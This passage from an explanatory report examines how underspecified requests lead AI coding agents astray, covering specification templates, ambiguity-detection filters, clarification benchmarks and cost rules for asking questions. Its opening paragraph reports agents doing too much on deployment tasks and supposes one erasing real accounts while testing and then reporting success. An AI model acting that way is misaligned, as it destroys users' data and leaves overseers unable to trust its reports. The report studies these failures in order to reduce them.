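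How much harm a gap does depends on what the agent can reach. On tasks that involved deployment and network traffic, the agents tested by Ji and colleagues did too much in 59.8% of all runs, compared with 14.4% for tasks such as closing old issues. An unstated constraint on a log file's format is a nuisance, but in the deletion service, the unstated constraint might be that the agent must not test its program on the live database. An agent could then write a correct program, erase real accounts while testing it, and report success.

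A constraint that the operator states at the start may not stay in force throughout a long run, because the harness may shorten the record of earlier messages to save space, and the constraint can be lost in the process. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the danger comes from omitting the constraints rather than from shortening the record in itself.

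## Which parts of a specification are worth writing down?

The agents tested by Huang and colleagues often finished the work but broke rules that the request hadn't stated clearly. Operators with limited time therefore have good reason to write down constraints, but they could also write down goals, examples, edge cases and much else. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what people gain by specifying more of these things.

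### Three levels of specification

The 72 participants had all taken a requirements engineering course within the past five years. Each wrote one Python function with the help of the free version of ChatGPT-4o. Half worked on a function that suggests meeting times, and half on one that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests.

Everyone with the same task got the same short description, but each group had to do a different amount of writing before prompting the model. One group of 24 wrote no specification, another filled in a short template, and a third filled in a full one.

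| The template asked for | Short | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs, with formats and assumptions | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs, with format and ordering | Yes | Yes |
| Constraints that restrict valid behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance criteria in Given-When-Then form | Yes | No |
| Assumptions about the system | Yes | No |
| Functional requirements | No | Yes |
| Invariants | No | Yes |
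| Negative requirements (what the system must not do) | No | Yes |
| Edge cases | No | Yes |
| Tie-breaking rules (priorities among valid outcomes) | No | Yes |

All participants wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. They then predicted how the code would do on hidden tests. Onagh and Nayebi had written 33 hidden tests for each task in advance, based on the task description and "plausible domain rules".

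### What the meeting-slot request leaves open

The meeting function takes a day's calendar events and a meeting length, and returns a list of valid start times. According to the description, these should respect "typical working hours" and not conflict with existing events. If nothing fits, it returns an empty list.

Take an invented day with events from 09:00 to 10:30 and from 12:00 to 16:00. We want a one-hour meeting, and working hours are 09:00 to 17:00. Five reasonable programs give five different answers:

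| What the program suggests | Start times |
|---|---|
| Every full or half hour at which the meeting fits | 10:30, 11:00, 16:00 |
| Full hours only | 11:00, 16:00 |
| The earliest start in each free period | 10:30, 16:00 |
| Full and half hours, if the meeting starts before 17:00 | 10:30, 11:00, 16:00, 16:30 |
| Full and half hours, with a break between meetings | None |

Suppose the operator wants the first program. These statements would settle the open points:

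| Open point | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What are working hours, and must the whole meeting fit? | Every suggested meeting starts at 09:00 or later and ends by 17:00. | Invariant |
| Can a meeting start as soon as another ends? | Every suggested meeting ends by the time an event starts, or starts once that event has ended. | Invariant |
| Which start times count? | The list contains every full or half hour that meets the two rules above, and no other time. | Invariant |
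| Can the program alter the calendar? | The function must not change the list of events it receives. | Negative requirement |
| What if two events overlap? | The function must not reject overlapping events. | Negative requirement |
| Which time comes first? | Earlier start times come before later ones. | Tie-breaking rule |

For a meeting of length d and events that run from b to e, the first two invariants allow a start time s if:

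09:00 ≤ s and s + d ≤ 17:00

s + d ≤ b or s ≥ e, for every event

Without the third invariant, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the whole table. The ban on changing the events rules out a fault that wouldn't show in the returned list. A program could return the right times but remove events from the calendar as it searches.

The six statements don't mention lunch. An operator who wants noon kept free would still reject the program.

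### Fewer failures with the full template

The first row of the next table gives the average number of hidden tests failed. The other rows give the percentage of tests failed within each type.

| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Omitted constraints (%) | 76.5 | 71.1 | 51.4 |
| Violated invariants (%) | 92.7 | 85.4 | 31.5 |
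| Tie-breaking failures (%) | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Edge-case failures (%) | 48.2 | 47.9 | 31.0 |
| Unsupported assumptions (%) | 58.3 | 49.5 | 23.6 |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% compared with no template, and the full one reduced them by 47.2%. Violated invariants fell the most, by 66.1% with the full template. Tie-breaking failures disappeared even with the short template, perhaps because it includes a prompt for the output's order. Still, only one of the 72 submissions passed every test, and its author had used the full template.

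The three groups differ significantly in a simple comparison (p < 0.001). In a model that adjusts for other factors, the full template is associated with 52% fewer failures (95% interval 7 to 76%, p = 0.029), but this is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The two analyses are hard to reconcile. The simple comparison implies that submissions typically differed from their group's average by about 5 tests, so a gap of 10 tests between groups of 24 is very large. The adjusted model's wide interval may therefore reflect its assumptions more than the data.

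The design of the tests is a bigger problem. Onagh and Nayebi sorted the hidden tests into the five failure types in the table, and the full template has a heading for four of them, so its users had to think about almost exactly the categories the tests covered. The experiment shows that headings help when they match the likely faults, but it doesn't show that these headings match the faults in other projects. A template with headings for speed or security might not have helped here.

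The participants also had to guess rules that an operator would know. A participant who specified working hours of 08:00 to 18:00 could build exactly that and still fail tests that assume other hours. Operators who specify their own programs might therefore gain more than the participants did.

### Can the experiment rank the elements?

Onagh and Nayebi also compared specifications that contained a given element with those that didn't. The odds of passing are the number of tests passed divided by the number failed. An odds ratio of 2 means these odds were twice as high when the element was present.

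| Element | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 2.80 |
| Invariants | 2.62 |
| Negative requirements | 2.62 |
| Tie-breaking rules | 1.99 |
| Exception handling | 1.48 |
| Constraints | 1.36 (not significant) |
| Acceptance criteria | 0.37 |

Only the short template, which was the weaker one, asked for acceptance criteria, so their presence mostly shows which template a writer received. This is a simpler explanation for why acceptance criteria appear to do harm than the one Onagh and Nayebi give. They also reject the idea that the criteria do harm, but suggest that the criteria appear more often in harder specifications with more expected behaviors.

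The averages support this. Submissions written with the full template passed an average of 21.62 tests and failed 11.38 (odds of 1.90), while those written with the short one passed 13.33 and failed 19.67 (odds of 0.68). The ratio of these odds is 2.80, the same as the odds ratio for functional requirements, another element that only the full template requested. Its inverse is 0.36, close to the odds ratio for acceptance criteria. Invariants and negative requirements have the same odds ratio as each other and are associated with the same reductions in every type of failure, probably because the same people wrote both.

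The odds ratios therefore restate the difference between the templates, and an operator can't use them to decide which line to write first. Deciding that would require an experiment that adds one element at a time. The ratios also aren't evidence against Given-When-Then examples, since no group combined them with invariants.

### After the requirement changed

Participants then received one more requirement, which for the meeting function was that meetings on Fridays must not start after 15:00. The function as described receives no weekday, so the program needs a new input or has to read the date from the events, which is impossible on a free day because there are no events.

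Eight submissions then failed at least one hidden test that they had passed before: two without a template, two with the short one and four with the full one. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that the full template led to more but shallower regressions. However, the group averages correspond to totals of about 2, 9 and 4 newly failed tests, so the affected submissions lost about one test each both without a template and with the full one. Only the two with the short template lost more. Users of the full template also had more passing tests to lose.

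After this second round, users of the short template rose from 2.55 to 3.96 on a five-point scale of hidden-test performance, close to the 4.13 that users of the full template reached. The group without a template barely improved, from 2.13 to 2.33. The full template's advantage over the short one may therefore lie mostly in the first draft, although the experiment doesn't explain how the short template's users nearly caught up.

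The templates also affected how people judged their code. Before the change, participants without a template overestimated their share of passed tests by 22.8 percentage points. Those with the short template overestimated it by 5.7 points, and those with the full one underestimated it by 22.2. The error with the full template was about as large as with no template, but it was safer, because underestimating a program wastes time on extra checks, while overestimating it may lead someone to put faulty code into use.

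### From a conversation to an agent

The participants decided what to tell a chatbot from 2024. On average, those with the full template mentioned only 60% of their specification's elements in their prompts, compared with 45% for those with the short one. A coding agent can read the whole specification from a file, so less should get lost, which could make a full specification more valuable. But an agent can also search an existing project for missing rules, which could make a full specification less valuable. The study's small stand-alone tasks had no existing project to search.

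There is less direct evidence from agents. *CodeSpec* (2026) tests a system that gives an agent two executable specifications, one of behavior and one of architecture. The agent's programs passed 70.7% of the tests with both specifications, 64.0% without the behavior specification, and 66.6% without the architecture specification. The agent completely solved nine, six, and seven tasks respectively, so the difference between removing one specification and removing the other could be chance.

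*FeatureBench* (2026) removed function signatures and other interface details from 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro then solved two fewer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex one fewer. Showing the agents the tests made a much larger difference. The share of tasks solved rose from 10% to 60% for Gemini and from 20% to 63% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Tests state expected behavior precisely, but the same tests were also used to grade the work.

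Describing the method can help too. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the detail in descriptions of short programming tasks. On a set of parallel programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 67% with the original descriptions and 97% with the most detailed ones. The most useful additions included rules for inputs and outputs, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns. However, a model wrote the detailed versions with access to the reference solution. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), algorithmic detail was the most frequent improvement to a prompt, in 57% of cases. An operator who hasn't solved the problem usually can't supply this kind of detail.

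General background about a project seems to help much less. Many projects contain a context file, such as AGENTS.md, that gives agents standing instructions and a project overview. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found no significant gain in success from these files, which raised costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions, but the overviews didn't help. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what the project's documentation doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions.

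*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents lacked implementation skill rather than facts about the project. However, the study used so few tasks that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

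### When more text makes things worse

Adding a requirement to a prompt tends to make a model less likely to meet the others. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions. Models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict.

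The average requirement is still worth writing down. Stating a requirement raised the rate at which models met it by about 23 percentage points. Going from one requirement to 19 lowered the rate for each by about 14 points, or less than one point per added line. An extra line therefore gains about 23 points for its own requirement and loses roughly 14 in total across the 18 others. This is only a rough estimate, since the figures come from different sets of models and prompts, but it shows that the net loss comes from requirements the model would have met anyway. These lower compliance with the others by the same amount and gain nothing.

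Models reliably met 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in particular situations. The Friday rule is conditional, so an operator should write it down, whereas "return the times as a list" is about format and probably doesn't need to be stated. Leaving out a requirement that models usually meet still carries some risk, because large drops in compliance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

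Rules that go against a model's default behavior need the most attention. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72 to 86% of the rules overall, and every model did 3.6 to 7.4 points worse on rules that opposed its default behavior. All the tasks had long lists of rules, so the experiment can't show whether shorter lists would have helped.

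*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also finds more failures when a constraint opposes the model's defaults, and suggests that "do not use Y" is harder to follow than "use X". This is a reason to add a positive instruction to a negative requirement, such as adding "work on a copy" to "the function must not change the list of events". The paper proposes this kind of rewording but hasn't tested it.

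In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the AI also sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections when a specification exceeded a few pages. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) found that longer bug reports were associated with lower odds of a correct fix, though this may be partly because harder bugs get longer reports.

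Someone also has to keep the specification up to date. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined specifications in 266 projects. They conclude that implementation detail may help agents but makes specifications likely to go out of date. Invariants can last longer. In the banking study, the conservation invariant needed no changes when one-time operations became scheduled ones. For the meeting function, "start at 09:00 and add 30 minutes each time" would be wrong if the company switched to quarter hours, but the rule that no meeting overlaps an event would still hold.

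## Can an automatic filter find the gaps and ask about them?

Runs by Huang and colleagues showed that coding agents usually go ahead with a damaged request without asking questions. A pre-execution filter that asks on their behalf has to detect a gap, decide whether it is worth the operator's time, and write a question the operator can answer. Some filters use a language model to judge the text of the request. Others have a model write several programs from the same request and compare how the programs behave.

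### Judging the text

A filter that judges the text works in three steps:

1. It sends the request to a model with a description of the faults to look for, and perhaps a few examples.
2. The model returns a verdict, ideally with the words or the missing information at fault.
3. A clear request goes straight to the coding agent. For an unclear one, a model writes a question, and the operator's answer becomes part of the request.

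*Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant in which one model identifies unclear prompts and another writes questions about them.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably five models judge whether a task is ambiguous. Its benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 short programming tasks, each with four ambiguous versions. One version asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could return 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The researchers showed the models the original and ambiguous versions and asked whether each was ambiguous.

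Recall was high for most of the models, but precision stayed close to 50%. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous requirements of each type. The comparison appears to use equal numbers of original and ambiguous requirements, so a filter that flagged everything would also have a precision of 50%. The published figures for ambiguous words in one part of the benchmark imply that Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the ambiguous requirements and about 94% of the originals, while GPT-4 flagged 79% and about 64%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not reflect how current models perform.

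Many of the flags would also have been hard to turn into questions. For ambiguous sentence structure in one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 detected an ambiguity without identifying its source in 73% of cases, and gave plausible readings or ways to clarify the requirement in only 17%.

Training a model to detect defective task descriptions can help. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained a small classifier called SpecValidator on original task descriptions and on versions with vaguer words, a missing constraint or typing errors. It reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) The comparison favors SpecValidator because its training data contained the same kinds of artificial defects as the test, while the larger models saw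 at most four examples.

SpecValidator's most common mistake was confusing complete descriptions with ones that lacked a constraint, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

Akli and colleagues also ran the classifier on 456 unaltered descriptions, and it flagged 83. Three researchers checked the 33 flagged descriptions from MBPP and agreed that 24 were underspecified. This is a good result for a filter trained on artificial faults, and it suggests that some "false alarms" in other studies may be correct.

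The other 50 flagged descriptions came from LiveCodeBench, and the researchers considered them too long to check by hand. They argue that these are probably defective too, because an average of 7.7 out of ten models failed on them. But the paper's pass rates imply that about 7.6 of the ten models fail on an average LiveCodeBench problem, so the flagged ones are hardly more difficult than the rest.

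### Comparing several programs

A filter can also test whether a request leads to different programs. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) is an early system of this type, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes several programs from the same request, independently of each other.
2. The filter generates a set of inputs and runs every program on all of them.
3. If the outputs agree, the request goes through.
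4. If they differ, a model compares the programs, identifies the choice that separates them, and turns it into a question.

This automates Davis's suggestion to ask ten people how they interpret a sentence. SpecFix, a later tool by Jia and colleagues, uses the comparison to repair the description instead of asking the operator.

Suppose the model's samples for the deletion request include the earlier programs 1 (erases after 90 days without a login), 2 (blocks after a year) and 3 (erases if the status is "inactive"). The filter runs them on three test accounts:

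| Test account | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last login 4 months ago, status "active" | Erases | Keeps | Keeps |
| Last login yesterday, status "inactive" | Keeps | Keeps | Erases |
| Last login 2 years ago, status "active" | Erases | Blocks | Keeps |

Every row shows a disagreement. The second row raises the question of whether "inactive" refers to logins or to the status field, and the third also shows that "delete" could mean erasing or blocking. The filter can show the operator the affected account, because a question about a specific account is easier to answer than one about the meaning of a word.

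Programs can also differ because one has a bug. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per requirement and counted how many pairs differed on at least one test. For GPT-4, the share rose from 14% for the original requirements to 28% for ambiguous ones on one set of tasks, but only from 23% to 31% on a harder set. When they compared programs from different models on the harder set, 51% of pairs differed even for the original requirements, and 57% for the ambiguous ones. A filter that asked a question whenever programs differed would therefore also interrupt the operator over many clear requests.

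The filter takes longer on larger tasks. Writing five short functions takes seconds, but five attempts at a change to a large project could take hours. The programs also have to be safe to run, so the filter for the deletion service would need a copy of the database.

### When every program makes the same guess

Suppose a share m of the programs that a model might write follows one reading of the request and the rest follow another. With k samples, the chance that the filter sees both readings is:

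1 − (1 − m)ᵏ − mᵏ

If one program in ten takes the less common reading, the filter finds the ambiguity 41% of the time with five samples and 88% of the time with twenty. If no program takes that reading, m is 0 and the filter can't find the ambiguity, no matter how many samples it draws.

One Orchid requirement is to compute "the product of the digits" of a number. The original task was to multiply only the odd digits, so the right answer for 3526 is 15. A model given only the shorter text will almost certainly multiply all four digits and get 180. All the samples would then agree, and the filter would let the request through.

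Pu and colleagues met the same problem when they removed information from office tasks. Agents failed every attempt at 164 of the 233 damaged versions, and for at least 18 of these, every attempt ended in the same state. Pu and colleagues discarded the 18 because each had become a new, complete task. For example, shortening "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users" produces a clear request for the wrong thing. Comparing programs would not warn an operator who left out the age range by accident.

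The test inputs can also hide a gap. If every sampled program for the deletion service relies on the login record, they will all delete customers who connect through other software. A model without information about that software won't create a test account for such a customer, and even if it did, the programs would still produce the same result.

Judging the text doesn't depend on disagreement, so it could in principle catch such a gap. A model might have learned from examples at other companies that login records are often incomplete, though nothing in the request prompts it to ask about this.

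### Finding gaps in real work

Orchid's requirements are a sentence or two long. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice missing information while working on a real project. They had GPT-4o summarize each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified without its important details. Agents received either the full issue or the summary, and could ask questions. A neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said their success depended on having all the details.

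The table shows how often agents asked about a full issue (false alarms) and failed to ask about a summary (misses), in percent.

| Model | False alarms, neutral | Misses, neutral | False alarms, strong | Misses, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

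The stronger prompt mostly made Llama ask about everything, made DeepSeek ask less, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. An operator therefore can't assume that an instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" will work the same way with a different model.

Claude Sonnet 4's result is good, but the gaps were unusually obvious. On average, the summaries contained about 18% of the words in the full issue, and GPT-4o had instructions to make them too abstract to solve. A request that is missing one rule out of twenty would be much harder to recognize as incomplete.

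*SLR-Eval* (2026) covers harder cases and newer models. It gave 23 agents 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and Python. Each agent could read the code and past proposals, and had to list problems with the new proposal and suggest changes. The paper graded the agents against 1,726 points that maintainers had raised or agreed on when they reviewed the same proposals. One proposal would let Kubernetes applications divide their processes into groups, but it didn't say whether one group may start if another can't.

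The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the maintainers, and all the agents missed the same 35.6% of the points. Omissions made up 58% of the problems the maintainers found. On average, the agents found 22.8% of these omissions, a lower share than for ambiguity, inconsistency or ineffective designs. When agents found a problem, they met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it.

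These scores don't apply directly to operators' requests. An average of 15 reviewers discussed each proposal, and a different group might have raised other points. The grading also ignores any point that the maintainers didn't raise, so it doesn't measure how many pointless questions an agent would ask. Still, the agents had access to the whole project and missed most omissions, so access to the code alone isn't enough to find them.

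### What false alarms do at scale

The share of a filter's questions that are worth asking depends on how many requests are underspecified. In an invented example, an operator sends 1,000 requests, of which 30% are underspecified. The filter flags 90% of the underspecified requests and 40% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Adequate | 280 | 420 | 700 |
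| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

More than half of the 550 questions are unnecessary, even though the filter finds nine out of ten gaps. In general, if b is the share of underspecified requests, r the recall and f the share of adequate requests that the filter flags, its precision is:

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

There is no single realistic value for b. Coding benchmarks are a poor guide because their makers often remove unclear tasks. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, expert annotators rated SWE-bench issues from 0 to 3 for how much information was missing, and the final 500 issues exclude the ones they found underspecified. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) later collected 112 issues that had a rating of 2 or 3 and a detailed explanation of what was missing.

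Other estimates of how often specifications are incomplete vary widely. SpecValidator found that at least 24 of the 197 MBPP descriptions it examined (12%) were underspecified. Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions in real sessions left out something that later proved necessary. The hypothetical filter's precision would be 23% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

The next table applies the measured error rates to 1,000 requests of which 300 are underspecified.

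| Model and test | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Orchid (ambiguous words) | 291 | 658 | 31% |
| GPT-4, Orchid (ambiguous words) | 236 | 447 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, *Ambig-SWE* (moderate prompt) | 273 | 168 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, *Ambig-SWE* (strong prompt) | 246 | 21 | 92% |

Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are the same model, so the difference between 31% and 62% comes from the tests. Orchid's prompt asked directly whether there was an ambiguity, which may make the model more likely to report one. In the other experiment, the model could just continue with its task, and the gaps in the requests were larger. Developers of a filter should therefore measure its false alarms on their own requests.

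### When a question is worth asking

A filter doesn't need to ask about every gap. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is p × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c. Asking is therefore better when:

p × L > c

We can also write this as p > c / L. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the operator's time. If correcting the wrong log file format would take ten minutes, the agent should ask only if its guess is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistake would make the deletion job erase the wrong accounts, and restoring them would take 40 hours, the agent should ask when the chance of that mistake exceeds about 0.2%.

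By the same calculation, an imprecise filter can still be worthwhile. Suppose that in the invented example, the agent would have guessed wrong in half of the 270 correctly flagged cases. The 550 questions then take about 46 hours of the operator's time and prevent 135 mistakes, so the filter saves time overall if an average mistake wastes more than about 20 minutes. This assumes that the operator answers the last question as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when half the questions are pointless.

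*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask the user. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one open choice. But a model's rating of its own uncertainty may not match how often it is wrong, and a fixed threshold ignores how much harm a mistake would do. Under the cost rule, the threshold should be much lower for a job that erases accounts than for one that writes a log. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly made this distinction.

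Agents can adjust how many questions they ask when the prompt says how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The tasks involved using software tools, not writing code. Across 300 runs, the agent asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the busy one. The agent therefore kept about two-thirds of the gain while asking about half as many questions, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones.

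### Does asking lead to better programs?

In their experiment with damaged issues from SWE-bench Verified, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues also gave agents a simulated user who had the full issue. They told the agents that the user was holding back details and required them to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full description. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. Every model did significantly better with the user than without, by up to 74%.

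This result shows how much answers help an agent that already knows it should ask. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing, and a person reporting a bug usually wouldn't.

Pu and colleagues left the decision to the agents. The table shows the percentage of damaged SWE-Bench Pro issues that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

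| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 69 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 69 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 73 | 72 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly benefited, and it asked far more often than the others. The small changes for the other models could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, but its score on a measure of partial progress still rose by 7 points when a user was available, about as much as the scores of the models that did ask.

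Across all of Pu and colleagues' benchmarks, a model used as a judge found excessive questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. On the tool-use tasks, each of the five models asked questions in at least half of its runs and gained between 21 and 32 points.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) contains 419 programming problems from which people deleted a small amount of information, along with the questions an agent should ask and their answers. *CONTRA* (2026) used this benchmark to compare several ways of asking up to five questions per task. These included a simple prompt and Ask-or-Assume, a system by Edwards and Schuster that separates the search for gaps from the coding. According to *CONTRA*, both often miss necessary questions because they rely on the model to decide whether to ask.

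*CONTRA* proposes collecting many possible questions first and then discarding the unnecessary ones. This method got a higher F1 score for its questions than the simple prompt, Ask-or-Assume and *ClarifyGPT* with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored higher than the coding harnesses Claude Code and OpenHands with the same model. F1 measures only how well the questions were chosen, though a better choice should also lead to better programs.

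A single round of questions may not be enough. In Li, Wu and Chang's *ClarEval* (2026), the strongest agent identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first reply and had clarified 95% by the end of a longer conversation. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 63% and 93%. But the simulated user followed a script, and its replies may have hinted at what was still missing.

### Which questions are worth the operator's time?

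Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig tried to find out which missing details matter most. From the 112 highly underspecified issues, they derived six categories of information, such as error messages, expected behavior and steps to reproduce a bug. They removed one to three categories at a time from SWE-bench Verified issues. On 700 issues altered this way, one agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

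To divide this loss among the categories, they trained a model to predict success from the information present and calculated Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the categories could be added. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behavior had only 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

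The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people leave these details out. In its table, 65% of the 112 issues lacked error information and 33% lacked the expected behavior, but its text twice gives 65% for expected behavior and once gives 33% for error information. The five annotated examples in its appendix don't show which version is right, since four lack the expected behavior and three lack error information. The discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions, that the details people omit most often are not the ones that help most. If the table is right, error information is both the detail people omit most often and the one that helps most.

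The order also reflects the type of work. Most SWE-bench issues report bugs, and an error message can lead an agent straight to the faulty code. The request for a deletion service has no error message to ask for, and it doesn't specify the expected behavior, such as what happens to unpaid invoices.

A question about an important detail is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the damaged version didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do:

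| Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|
| Can you share the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error)? | In what order does the middleware run? |
| Which Python version do you use? | What is the optimal version? |
| Can you provide a 10-line script that shows the problem? | Can you describe your entire architecture? |

An agent should ask the accountant "Should we keep an account that owes us money?" but not "Which foreign keys refer to the accounts table?", because it can find the second answer in the code. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models explored the project first and asked roughly four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

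Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig then trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to write questions. They rewarded it for questions that didn't repeat the issue, were specific to it, had an answer and concerned an important category. The same coding agent attempted 250 damaged issues with help from different question writers.

| Question writer | Issues solved (%) | Questions per issue |
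|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6 | – |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the loss and asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. Their results differ by only three issues, so they are best treated as equal. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that nobody could answer, and CLARITI asked none.

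It is less certain why CLARITI works. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. The paper takes this as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and an early version of CLARITI solved just 24.2% of the issues even though 38% of its questions were answerable. Something other than this share must explain most of the difference in success rate.

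Even the best question writers therefore ask mostly questions without a usable answer. We can add this to the cost rule. If a is the chance that the operator can answer, the agent should ask when:

a × p × L > c

With a at 0.37, a mistake has to be about 2.7 times as costly or as likely to justify the same question.

### Asking before, during or after the first steps

An agent may not know what to ask until it has read the project, but a late question can mean redoing work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during long tasks. An answer about the goal was very valuable at the start but had almost no value after the agent had completed 10% of its work. Answers about inputs, such as which file or data source to use, remained useful until about the halfway point. Asking any type of question after that point led to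 worse results than never asking.

These were general long workflows, so the exact percentages may differ for coding. But the order makes sense for the deletion service. If the operator explains after an hour that "delete" means "block", the agent has to rewrite most of the program, whereas learning which of two databases holds the invoices may only require changing one line.

The result supports asking about goals before work starts, but a filter can still look for answers first. It can read the code, tests and documentation without changing them, drop the questions it can answer from them, and ask the operator the rest.

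### The user who knows everything

Nearly all of these experiments used a simulated user, usually a language model given the full task description. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than a real person. It answers at once, reads every question carefully and never contradicts itself. A busy operator may reply "whatever you think is best", answer only the first of five questions, or not reply until the next morning.

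The simulated user also has the answers because researchers create each gap by deleting part of a complete description. This is a fair test of whether an agent can recover lost information, but a poor model of an operator who has never thought about unpaid invoices or doesn't know that some customers connect through another program.

Better simulations can fix part of this. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues had theirs reply "I don't have that information" when the issue didn't contain an answer, and Pu and colleagues had theirs tell the agent to use its best judgment on anything except the deleted details. In both cases, the agent only wasted a question, because passing the tests didn't require any detail missing from the original description. A real operator, however, may not know the answer to the most important question.

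## Which requirements can no check of the request find?

A check of the request can't find a requirement that depends on a fact the operator doesn't know. The request gives no hint of the fact, and the operator, if asked, will either say "I don't know" or confidently give a wrong answer. Sometimes an agent could find the fact in the project. In other cases, nobody can know it until a version of the program exists.

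### A retry that charges customers twice

In the payment example from Liu and colleagues, the user wants a module that retries timed-out payments. The logs show that most of these payments had gone through and only the response was lost, so retrying them would charge many customers twice.

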